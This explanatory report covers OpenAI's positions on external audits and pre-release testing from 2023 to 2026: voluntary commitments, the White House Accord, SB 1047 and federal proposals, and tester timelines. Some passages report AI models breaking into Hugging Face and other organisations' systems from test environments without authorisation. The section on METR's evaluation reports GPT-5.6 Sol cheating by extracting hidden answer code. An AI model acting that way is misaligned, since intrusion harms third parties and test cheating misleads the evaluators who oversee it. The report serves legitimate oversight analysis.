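# OpenAI's positions on external audits and independent pre-deployment testing

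## What OpenAI has promised voluntarily, from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI supports outside testing of its most capable models before their public release. In 2026 it also endorsed mandatory annual audits, two years after opposing a California bill that included an audit requirement. Much of the outside scrutiny it accepts still depends on voluntary promises. In the latest, made to the White House in September 2026, it agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December.

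AI companies have promised different things under the names "audit" and "testing". In external red-teaming, people outside the company attack a model's safeguards to find failures. OpenAI keeps a Red Teaming Network of individual experts, research institutions and civil society groups who look for cybersecurity, biological, chemical and societal risks, according to its February 2025 progress report, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. In a third-party assessment, an outside organisation evaluates a model, or the company's own tests of it. The American and British governments' AI institutes did this with OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own safety rules and the law. The auditor that OpenAI has agreed to hire would do roughly that, by examining whether its internal controls work.

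An audit of whether a company followed its rules can reach a different result from a test of its model. A company may follow weak rules exactly and still release a dangerous model, and a model may do well in red-teaming even if the company skipped half of its procedures.

Four organisations are the main outside assessors of OpenAI's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how well models can carry out long tasks without human help. Apollo Research, which started in London, studies whether models deceive the people who run them. The other two are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both had "AI Safety Institute" in their names until 2025, and older documents use the earlier names.

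### The essay and the commitments of 2023

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on how the company meant to approach AGI, its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. He wrote that "it's important that efforts like ours submit to independent audits before releasing new systems", and that the company would say more about this later that year.

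This is a weak promise. Altman presented it as the company's opinion, named no auditor or standard, and gave a date only for further discussion. He did not explain whether "audits" meant tests of a model or checks on the company, but he was clear that they should be independent and take place before release. In the same passage, he wrote that independent review before training starts might become important "at some point". He also favoured public standards for when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model, and wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale. None of these statements gave anyone a way to check on OpenAI, or to respond to a lapse except by citing the essay.

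OpenAI and six other companies made more definite commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns. They also promise to develop a detailed red-teaming regime, "drawing on independent domain experts, for all major public releases of new models" within the document's scope. The regime must give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, a model's ability to help find and exploit software flaws, its use of tools and control of physical systems, its capacity to copy itself, and bias and discrimination.

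The clause required independent testers only in a weak sense. The word "external" ruled out purely in-house testing, and independent experts had to be involved somewhere in the regime. But "independent" described the experts, and the clause did not require an outside organisation to run the tests. A company could comply by hiring a few biologists on contract, choosing what to show them, and writing up the results itself. The clause gave no outside body a right of access and did not oblige companies to wait for the outsiders' findings or act on them. It did not cover compliance audits.

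The scope is also unclear. The commitments took effect immediately, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. They cover only generative models that are more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every later flagship model. If it means the time of each release, they don't cover a new model that is slightly less powerful than a rival's. On either reading, they may not cover a model that gains one new dangerous skill without being more powerful overall.

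No one had the job of checking whether the companies kept these commitments, and the text contains no penalty for a breach. The companies agreed to publish reports on significant new models, including safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, but they could leave out dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose. They also agreed to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses, which brings in some scrutiny after release. The White House presented the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

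OpenAI has assessed its own compliance. In the February 2025 report, it listed the system cards (the documents that report a model's safety tests) it had published since signing, including those for GPT-4o, o1 and the video model Sora, and cited its work with METR and Apollo Research. It also undertook to publish the system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, "before we expand access". OpenAI had already introduced the tool, so some users had it before anybody could read about its safety tests. Whether that broke the commitment depends on whether deep research counted as a significant new model within scope, which only OpenAI was in a position to decide.

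### The agreement with the US institute

In August 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that its AI Safety Institute had signed memoranda with OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. Each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models "prior to and following their public release". Access before release lets testers find problems while the developer can still fix them, and later access lets them examine the version that people are using. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

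This was a true third-party assessment, done by government staff, but the obligation was still weak. NIST did not announce a minimum number of days for testing, a definition of a "major" model, or any consequence for a company that withheld one. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as "non-legally binding agreements".

The arrangement produced a public result within four months. The American and British institutes jointly tested o1 before its release on 5 December 2024, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* is their overview of the tests. In the full report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) placed a disclaimer about the limitations of their results before their methods. In the o1 system card, OpenAI mentioned that the two institutes had evaluated "a version of the o1 model", but did not include their results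 or say how close that version was to the released one.

The institute was set up after Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Later that year his administration renamed the institute CAISI, and the testing continued. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* (2026) describes partnerships with CAISI and the UK institute on capability assessments and on safeguards against biological misuse. It credits them with "concrete improvements in our systems" but does not specify the improvements. In June 2026 OpenAI also agreed to comply with a voluntary Trump executive order on government reviews of AI models before release, according to Dent (2026), *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*.

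### The White House Accord of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. Other developers had similar incidents. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) mentions a testing incident at Meta and four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

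On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company, alongside the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI. The Accord has four steps:

- Each company should run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should keep models from hacking into systems.
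- An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board should oversee all of this and receive the reports of the internal teams and the external auditor.

The outside party in this scheme examines controls, but none of the steps Mascellino reports ties its work to the release of a model. On timing, the Accord therefore falls short of what Altman thought important in 2023. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, also point out that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised them before. OpenAI's board, for instance, has had a Safety and Security Committee since May 2024, with authority to delay a release.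 How independent such a committee can be is disputed. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics of the company, counts eleven directors on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, nine of whom also sit on the board of the for-profit business.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It creates no regulatory requirement, and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. The signatories acknowledge in the text that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump also spoke of naming an overseer and a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise.

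The pledges got deadlines only in December 2026, after the companies had met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), published on 6 December, lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

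It is unclear what kind of auditor this will be. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses controls, which is close to a compliance audit. According to the White House statement on the deadlines, quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire one "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like testing models. The Reuters report doesn't name an auditor for OpenAI or any other signatory.

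Avani Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord has a larger gap, because it leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm, Schellman, sells assessments of this sort and so has an interest in strict rules for them. Under the Accord, two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. If the same firm also helped to design the controls, its objectivity is in doubt. The timetable could create a similar conflict, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, and a company in a hurry could easily ask its new auditor to help write them.

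### OpenAI's case for outside testing, and what a promise is worth

OpenAI gives three reasons for outside testing. First, a company that builds a model, designs the tests and reads the results is liable to find what it hoped to find. Second, outsiders may have expertise the company lacks. OpenAI has praised the two institutes' work on biological misuse, for example, though so far the only evidence that the work changed anything is OpenAI's own account. Third, outside testing can build trust. In 2026 OpenAI helped to found the Appia Foundation, which is to turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI systems, and described third-party checks against such standards as a "critical missing trust layer". Its idea is that one organisation, or one country's institute, could then rely on evidence that another had produced.

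The worry about self-confirmation has some support. According to Duball, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. If the company did not act on its own employees' warnings, that is a fair reason to want somebody outside who can raise them too. OpenAI accepts that, for the argument from trust to hold, assessors should disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they had and how they validated the results. The o1 system card, written before OpenAI set out these principles, merely mentions the institutes, which would not have met this condition.

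These are good reasons for outside testing, but not for relying on a voluntary promise of it, because the company that makes the promise can also narrow or drop it. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, shows how a company can narrow a promise without breaching it. OpenAI published the framework in December 2023. As of February 2025, the framework allowed OpenAI to release only models that scored "medium" or lower for risk once safeguards were in place. OpenAI restated that rule in a report that also announced it was revising the risk thresholds, and OpenAI would decide whether to make a threshold stricter or looser. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation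 and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

OpenAI's record is better than the harshest version of this objection implies. The 2024 testing agreement outlasted the administration that made it, though OpenAI could have let it lapse with little consequence. Rugaber and colleagues report that, the day before the Accord, the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. But OpenAI was willing in both cases, and a promise is most useful when the company would rather not keep it, such as when a competitor is about to launch. None of the promises since 2023 carries a stated penalty for breaking it. OpenAI does face a class action over Hugging Face, which Duball describes, but the suit relies on a computer-fraud statute. OpenAI has since proposed making testing by CAISI compulsory, which is hard to reconcile with the view that voluntary promises are enough.

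## Whether the law should require audits, and who could stop a release

On 16 May 2023, two months before OpenAI signed the July 2023 commitments, Altman proposed much stricter rules to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy had asked him what rules he would make. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Altman said he would set up an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take a licence away. He would also write safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape. Finally, he said, "I would require independent audits", by experts from outside both the company and the agency who could say whether a model met the thresholds.

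Altman used "audits" to mean third-party assessments of models. Under his proposal, a company could not release a model that failed its tests, and it could lose its licence if it broke the rules. He did not want these requirements for the models that existed then. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was for systems approaching AGI, and he told Senator Jon Ossoff that it should begin at a threshold, preferably one based on capability, such as the ability to help create new biological agents.

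Altman (2023) was more cautious in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. He wanted models tested externally before release and the results published, but he asked the government only to "consider" a combination of "licensing or registration requirements" for the most capable models. Licensing would let an agency refuse to approve a model, whereas registration might only tell it that the model exists. OpenAI could therefore support quite different laws without contradicting the written testimony.

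### California's audit mandate

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required audits for developers of models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that both houses passed in late August, would have required these developers to write a safety protocol, test for catastrophic risks and take reasonable care to prevent them. From 1 January 2026, each developer would also have had to "annually retain a third-party auditor" to check its compliance. The auditor would see unredacted material, report any breaches and assess the company's internal controls. The company would publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and give the state's Attorney General the full one on request. An auditor who knowingly misrepresented something important could face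 a civil penalty.

The bill would have let developers release models without anybody's prior approval, but it prohibited the release of a model that posed "an unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer would have judged that risk first. If the Attorney General thought the developer had broken the law, the state could have asked a court for an injunction to stop the release.

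On 21 August 2024, a week before the final votes, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the whole bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. He argued that if states competed with those agencies for scarce experts, both would be weaker. He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

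Kwon never mentions the audit clause, so his letter is not evidence that OpenAI objected to audits as such, though the company was willing to see an audit mandate fail along with the rest of the bill. His argument about expertise is also weaker when applied to audits. A state official may well be badly placed to judge whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen, but checking whether a company followed its own written protocol takes much less secret knowledge, and SB 1047 gave that job to a private auditor anyway.

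Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would, and he noted that by OpenAI's reasoning California would never have passed its data privacy law. Kwon had listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported. As he described them, they would back the US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and fund AI education. He mentioned no duty on developers in any of them.

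Two former employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), were harsher in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*. They wrote that AI companies had already promised most of what the bill required, to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The bill's main change, in their view, was to make companies show the public that they were keeping those promises. They dismissed the threat that companies would leave California, because the bill covered any company doing business there, wherever it was based. They also alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures. A compliance audit could find such a violation, but testing the model probably would not reveal it.

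Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for reasons different from OpenAI's. Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't consider whether people used a system in high-risk settings. He did not criticise the audit clause. He also wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, which is close to the opposite of what Kwon had argued.

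Altman's tone in Washington had changed by May 2025, when he told the Senate that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). That year Wiener tried again with SB 53, an early version of which included annual independent audits from 2030. While the bill was before the legislature, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Legislators dropped the audit clause before the final vote, though it is unclear whether OpenAI's lobbying played a part. The summary of the passed bill in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists published safety protocols, reports of the most critical incidents and protection for whistleblowers, but no audits. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (California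 Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

### The federal blueprint of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to make an annual audit compulsory under federal law. The request is part of its plan *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), in which the order of the steps matters a good deal.

Congress would first make CAISI a permanent body and give it money, technical staff and access to classified computers. Once CAISI could do the work, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before public release. CAISI would measure what a model can do, examine its safeguards and recommend changes, but it would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. The law would set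 a deadline for the tests. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could release the model without penalty.

CAISI would also certify private organisations to carry out periodic technical assessments of the leading developers. These organisations would report to CAISI on things that pre-release tests can miss, such as a company's security, the models it uses only internally, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

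The annual audit is separate from both. Each large developer would hire an independent third party to check whether it complied with the federal safety rules and followed its own safety framework. Once all of this was in place, Congress would override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states work out a common set of rules and Congress then adopts them to replace the state versions.

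The audit proposal is close to the clause in SB 1047. In both, the company hires an independent auditor every year to check its compliance and internal controls. They differ mostly in what happens to the results.

| | California Legislature, SB 1047 | OpenAI, 2026 blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | "Large frontier developers", with no threshold given |
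| Subject of the audit | Duties in the bill, including the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and internal controls | Federal safety requirements, the company's own framework, internal controls and governance |
| Auditor's access | Unredacted materials, as necessary | Not specified |
| Audit report | Redacted copy public, full copy to the Attorney General on request | Not specified |
| Penalties for auditors | Civil penalties for serious misconduct | Not specified |
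| Audit standards | State regulations and best practice | Common standards that work across jurisdictions |

OpenAI may expect Congress to fill these gaps, since a blueprint is shorter than a bill. But how useful an audit is depends largely on how they are filled. If nobody has to publish the report or send it to a regulator, an auditor could find serious breaches and tell only the company.

The two versions also hold companies to different standards. Under both, the company writes its own safety rules. Under SB 1047, however, a developer could follow its rules exactly and still break the law by releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. The blueprint's nearest equivalent is a duty to put "appropriate safeguards" in place and explain why any remaining risks are "appropriately managed". An auditor would therefore have much less basis for faulting a company whose rules are weak.

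### The power to block a release

Since 2023 OpenAI has returned to supporting compulsory audits, but it has moved away from letting anyone outside the company stop a release. The licensing agency Altman proposed could have kept a model off the market, as could a court under SB 1047. Under the blueprint, CAISI could only advise against a release.

OpenAI gives two main reasons. It prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper", and it wants to protect iterative deployment, its practice of releasing systems step by step and learning from how people use them. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, gives a third reason in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), arguing that the government and the defenders of critical infrastructure need the most capable models quickly to stay ahead of attackers. These concerns are fair,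 since an agency with a veto and too few staff could hold up every important release in the country.

The most detailed objection comes from *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, that has the same title as the blueprint. Khan points out that the duty to test binds only as far as CAISI has the capacity to meet its deadlines, so "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest". If the deadline were 30 days, CAISI could test two models in that time, and three developers submitted models in the same week, one model could be released without a finished test. The rule would therefore be weakest when the most new models were arriving.

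Khan accepts that not wanting a single government censor between a company and a release is legitimate. She thinks publishing the findings, with liability for severe harm, would work for most risks but not the worst ones, because a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. She proposes funding CAISI in line with its workload or changing what happens when it is late, for instance by giving it a limited extension. The extension looks like an easy improvement. It would be a small burden on developers if CAISI had enough staff, and they would no longer benefit when CAISI was overloaded. It would become a veto only if CAISI could renew it indefinitely.

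Funding alone may not be enough for CAISI. Khan reads the main House bill as implying about $100 million a year for the center, but the people it needs can earn far more in industry.

Not all developers share OpenAI's view. Eight days after the blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed the tests. Anthropic sells the same kind of product and would face the same delays, so OpenAI can't easily argue that no frontier developer could accept a government veto.

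Khan also has doubts about the audits. The company would choose and pay its own auditor, and few people are qualified to do the work yet. She counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough for government staff to assess directly. Certified private assessors make more sense in fields with too many cases for the government to handle.

She also sees a danger in preemption, because Congress can override state law in a day, while CAISI would need years to develop some of its tests. If Congress overrode SB 53, which is already in force, before the federal system worked, developers could be subject to neither for a time. OpenAI's condition that the federal framework be "in place" first might prevent this if it means that CAISI can carry out the framework, and not only that Congress has passed it.

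### The state bills OpenAI now supports

While it waits for Congress, OpenAI has endorsed several state measures. In July 2026 Lehane praised California and New York for their frontier safety laws and Illinois for SB 315, which he said requires "independent verification of key disclosures". He listed audits among the elements that states should share, though he described only the Illinois law as requiring an outside check. OpenAI has also backed independent audits in a bill before the Massachusetts legislature.

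On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, which had passed the legislature and were awaiting Newsom's decision. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes SB 813 as a process for designating independent organisations that are qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and follow rules on independence and transparency. By his description, neither bill requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. In an early draft of AB 1405, from 2025, the California Legislature defined a "covered audit" as one that another state statute requires, so the rules would have applied only where another law required an audit. SB 1119, another of the four bills, would require audits, but only for chatbots that children use as companions, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

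SB 315 is thus the only state law on OpenAI's list that appears to compel an outside check of a frontier developer's safety claims. The lawmakers behind the three state laws, Senator Scott Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, want to go further. After new reports on the Hugging Face incident, they called for an independently verified agreement among the companies to pace development until safety research catches up, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office.

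### Where Congress stands

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate by mid-September 2026. None had yet established the mandatory safety rules OpenAI was asking for, and the Accord that followed two weeks later was voluntary.

The proposal closest to OpenAI's blueprint is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. It would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which also quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would be audited twice a year, rather than once, as OpenAI had suggested. Tech Times'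 *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward". In July, Restrepo wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) that another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI.

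*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft under negotiation in the Senate would let the federal government block unsafe models, place a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws, but it has argued against a federal veto over models. Five days before that report, Lehane had promised to support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed". He also wanted governments to set shared safety thresholds for slowing or stopping development, but he didn't say who would enforce them.

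### Two readings of the change

Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four California bills but had reconsidered after "the recent jump in capabilities". He cited Astra, OpenAI's newest model, and research showing that AI agents can do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. There is some evidence that the company did reconsider. In July he warned that states should not conduct "highly technical reviews", but two months later he endorsed SB 813, under which California would designate the organisations that assess AI risks. He repeated that OpenAI would prefer a federal system.

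This explanation covers only the September bills, but OpenAI had asked for mandatory audits three months earlier. Lehane also does not revisit SB 1047 or say whether opposing it was a mistake.

On the less charitable reading, OpenAI expects some regulation and wants a light, uniform version that suits large companies. Much of the support for this reading comes from Khan. The blueprint defines safety as the prevention of catastrophes and leaves out privacy, fraud and discrimination, a choice she calls defensible but convenient. CAISI would develop its methods together with the companies it tests. A startup that reached the frontier would then need audits and federal tests, which its established rivals could afford more easily. OpenAI replies that the rules should apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, but this would protect small companies only while they stay small.

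Both readings can be partly true, since a company may be sincerely worried and still prefer a law it helped design. The critics have the better case on preemption. OpenAI already wanted federal rules in place of state ones in 2024, so new capabilities cannot be the reason it wants them now. OpenAI deserves more credit on audits, because it has backed mandates in Illinois and Massachusetts that could bind it before Congress overrides any state law. Its opposition to letting CAISI block a release is harder to defend by its own reasoning. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that licensing would become necessary as models grew more powerful, and that argument is stronger now if their capabilities have jumped.

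## How much time testers have had before release

The 2024 agreement with the US institute set no minimum number of days for testing. In its 2026 blueprint, OpenAI asks for a deadline on CAISI's tests but doesn't propose a length. In practice, OpenAI has decided how long outside testers get with a model before release, and the recorded periods range from three days to several months.

### The Financial Times report

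On 11 April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had slashed the time and resources it spent on safety testing, citing eight people familiar with the company's testing. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces her story at length. According to the story, staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate new models, down from several months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, launched in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI hoped to release the following week. Her sources blamed pressure from competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI.

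One person who tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A one-week test would have missed them, unless testers had since become much faster.

The sources also objected to which models OpenAI tested. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models for dangerous tasks, which means training them further on specialised material such as virology, to find out how much they could help someone determined to misuse them. According to the newspaper, it had done this only to a limited extent, and with an older, weaker model. OpenAI also ran safety tests on checkpoints (versions saved during training) and then kept improving the model before release. A former member of its technical staff called that "bad practice".

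Accounts from eight people who know the process are good evidence that testing had become shorter, which OpenAI did not deny, but weaker evidence of how much shorter. Readers can't tell how many of the eight worked for OpenAI or had a grievance against it, and people who are happy with their deadlines have little reason to talk to a reporter. Comparing six months with a few days is also somewhat unfair, because the first figure is the testing period for one model and the second is the shortest time anyone had for another.

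Published records support part of the story. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists them, though miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and only spot-checked the results. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, so six months of testing is plausible. But METR tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini for 15 days by OpenAI's count, or three weeks by METR's, so "less than a week" can be true only of other testers.

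### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI told the newspaper that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating tests. It said there was no agreed method for work such as fine-tuning, but that it used the best methods available to it and described them openly in its reports. It also said that it had tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks, and put safeguards in place, and that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

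Within days, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that accounts of reduced testing were not "very fair".

The claim about automation is reasonable for existing tests, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and mark the answers. The claim is less convincing for the kind of discovery that took two months with GPT-4. It also barely addresses outside testers, who have to adapt their own tests to a model they have only just received.

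Automated results can take a lot of human work to interpret, as METR (2026) found with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400) if it discarded those attempts. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It did not blame a lack of time, but sorting honest solutions from cheating is slow work even when the tests are automated.

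### Early and final versions

In July 2025, OpenAI wrote in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, that outside assessors of o3 had received "early checkpoints, as well as the final launch candidate models". The assessors included METR, Apollo Research, the American and British institutes, and Pattern Labs, which tested the model's hacking skills. The longest continuous access any of them had was more than two weeks but not more than three.

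This partly answers the complaint for o3, because some outsiders were able to test a model that OpenAI was ready to launch. But OpenAI did not say how long each assessor had with each version, so an assessor could have had two weeks with an early checkpoint and one afternoon with the launch candidate. The UK institute tested "an early version of the safeguards". The answer also covers only outside assessors of o3, whereas the *Financial Times* described a wider practice that included OpenAI's own tests.

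OpenAI could support the claim that the checkpoint and the released model are "basically identical" by running the same dangerous-capability tests on both and publishing both sets of scores. A small difference would justify using the checkpoint.

GPT-4 had a long testing period before release, but OpenAI acknowledged in the model's system card that METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, had not tested the version the company released.

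GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, shows why the number of days testers have is a poor measure by itself. OpenAI said that it had fixed an issue with the model's safeguards, and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards). But the UK institute could not properly test whether that final configuration worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Another month with the earlier configuration would not have shown whether the fix worked, but a week with the final one, and enough access to attack it repeatedly, might have.

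### The Preparedness Framework revision of April 2025

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, four days after the *Financial Times* story. It released o3 the next day and noted in the model's system card that this was the first launch under the new version. METR and the other assessors had therefore done most of their work before the public could read the rules that applied to the release.

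The framework adopted as policy what OpenAI had told the newspaper about testing speed. It relies on automated "scalable evaluations" that can keep up with frequent releases, and adds slower "deep dives" by experts to check the automated results. It does not set a minimum period for either.

Under the framework, OpenAI also "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. The framework requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

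A sensible argument for this clause is that withholding a dangerous model may prevent little harm if a similar one is already on the market, and the company that holds back loses customers to the less careful one. But Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, "not safety", governs the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, saw a race to the bottom.

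The clause lets OpenAI lower its own standard for safeguards in response to a competitor's release, but it does not permit shorter tests. Competition was also the reason the newspaper's sources gave for the shorter tests. OpenAI would have to judge, when it most wanted to launch, whether the rival's system was really as dangerous as its own.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. He had told the *Financial Times* that if OpenAI was not keeping this commitment, the public deserved to know. He was "overall happy" about the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

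### The record by model

Most of the published testing periods come from METR's reports and OpenAI's system cards. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* includes METR's comments on o3, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model and release | Tester | Time before release | Version tested | What the tester could not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
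| GPT-4, March 2023 | METR | Unpublished | Early versions | Fine-tune the model |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Pre-release version | Put a confident upper limit on its abilities |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Early checkpoints and launch candidates, for assessors as a group | Try more than simple software for running the model as an agent |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Pre-release checkpoints, the first on 10 July | Reach its conclusions without relying partly on OpenAI's assertions |
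| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Unpublished | Final checkpoint, and a version without the usual guardrails | Measure its software skills robustly |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Near-final version | Treat low rates of bad behaviour as strong evidence |
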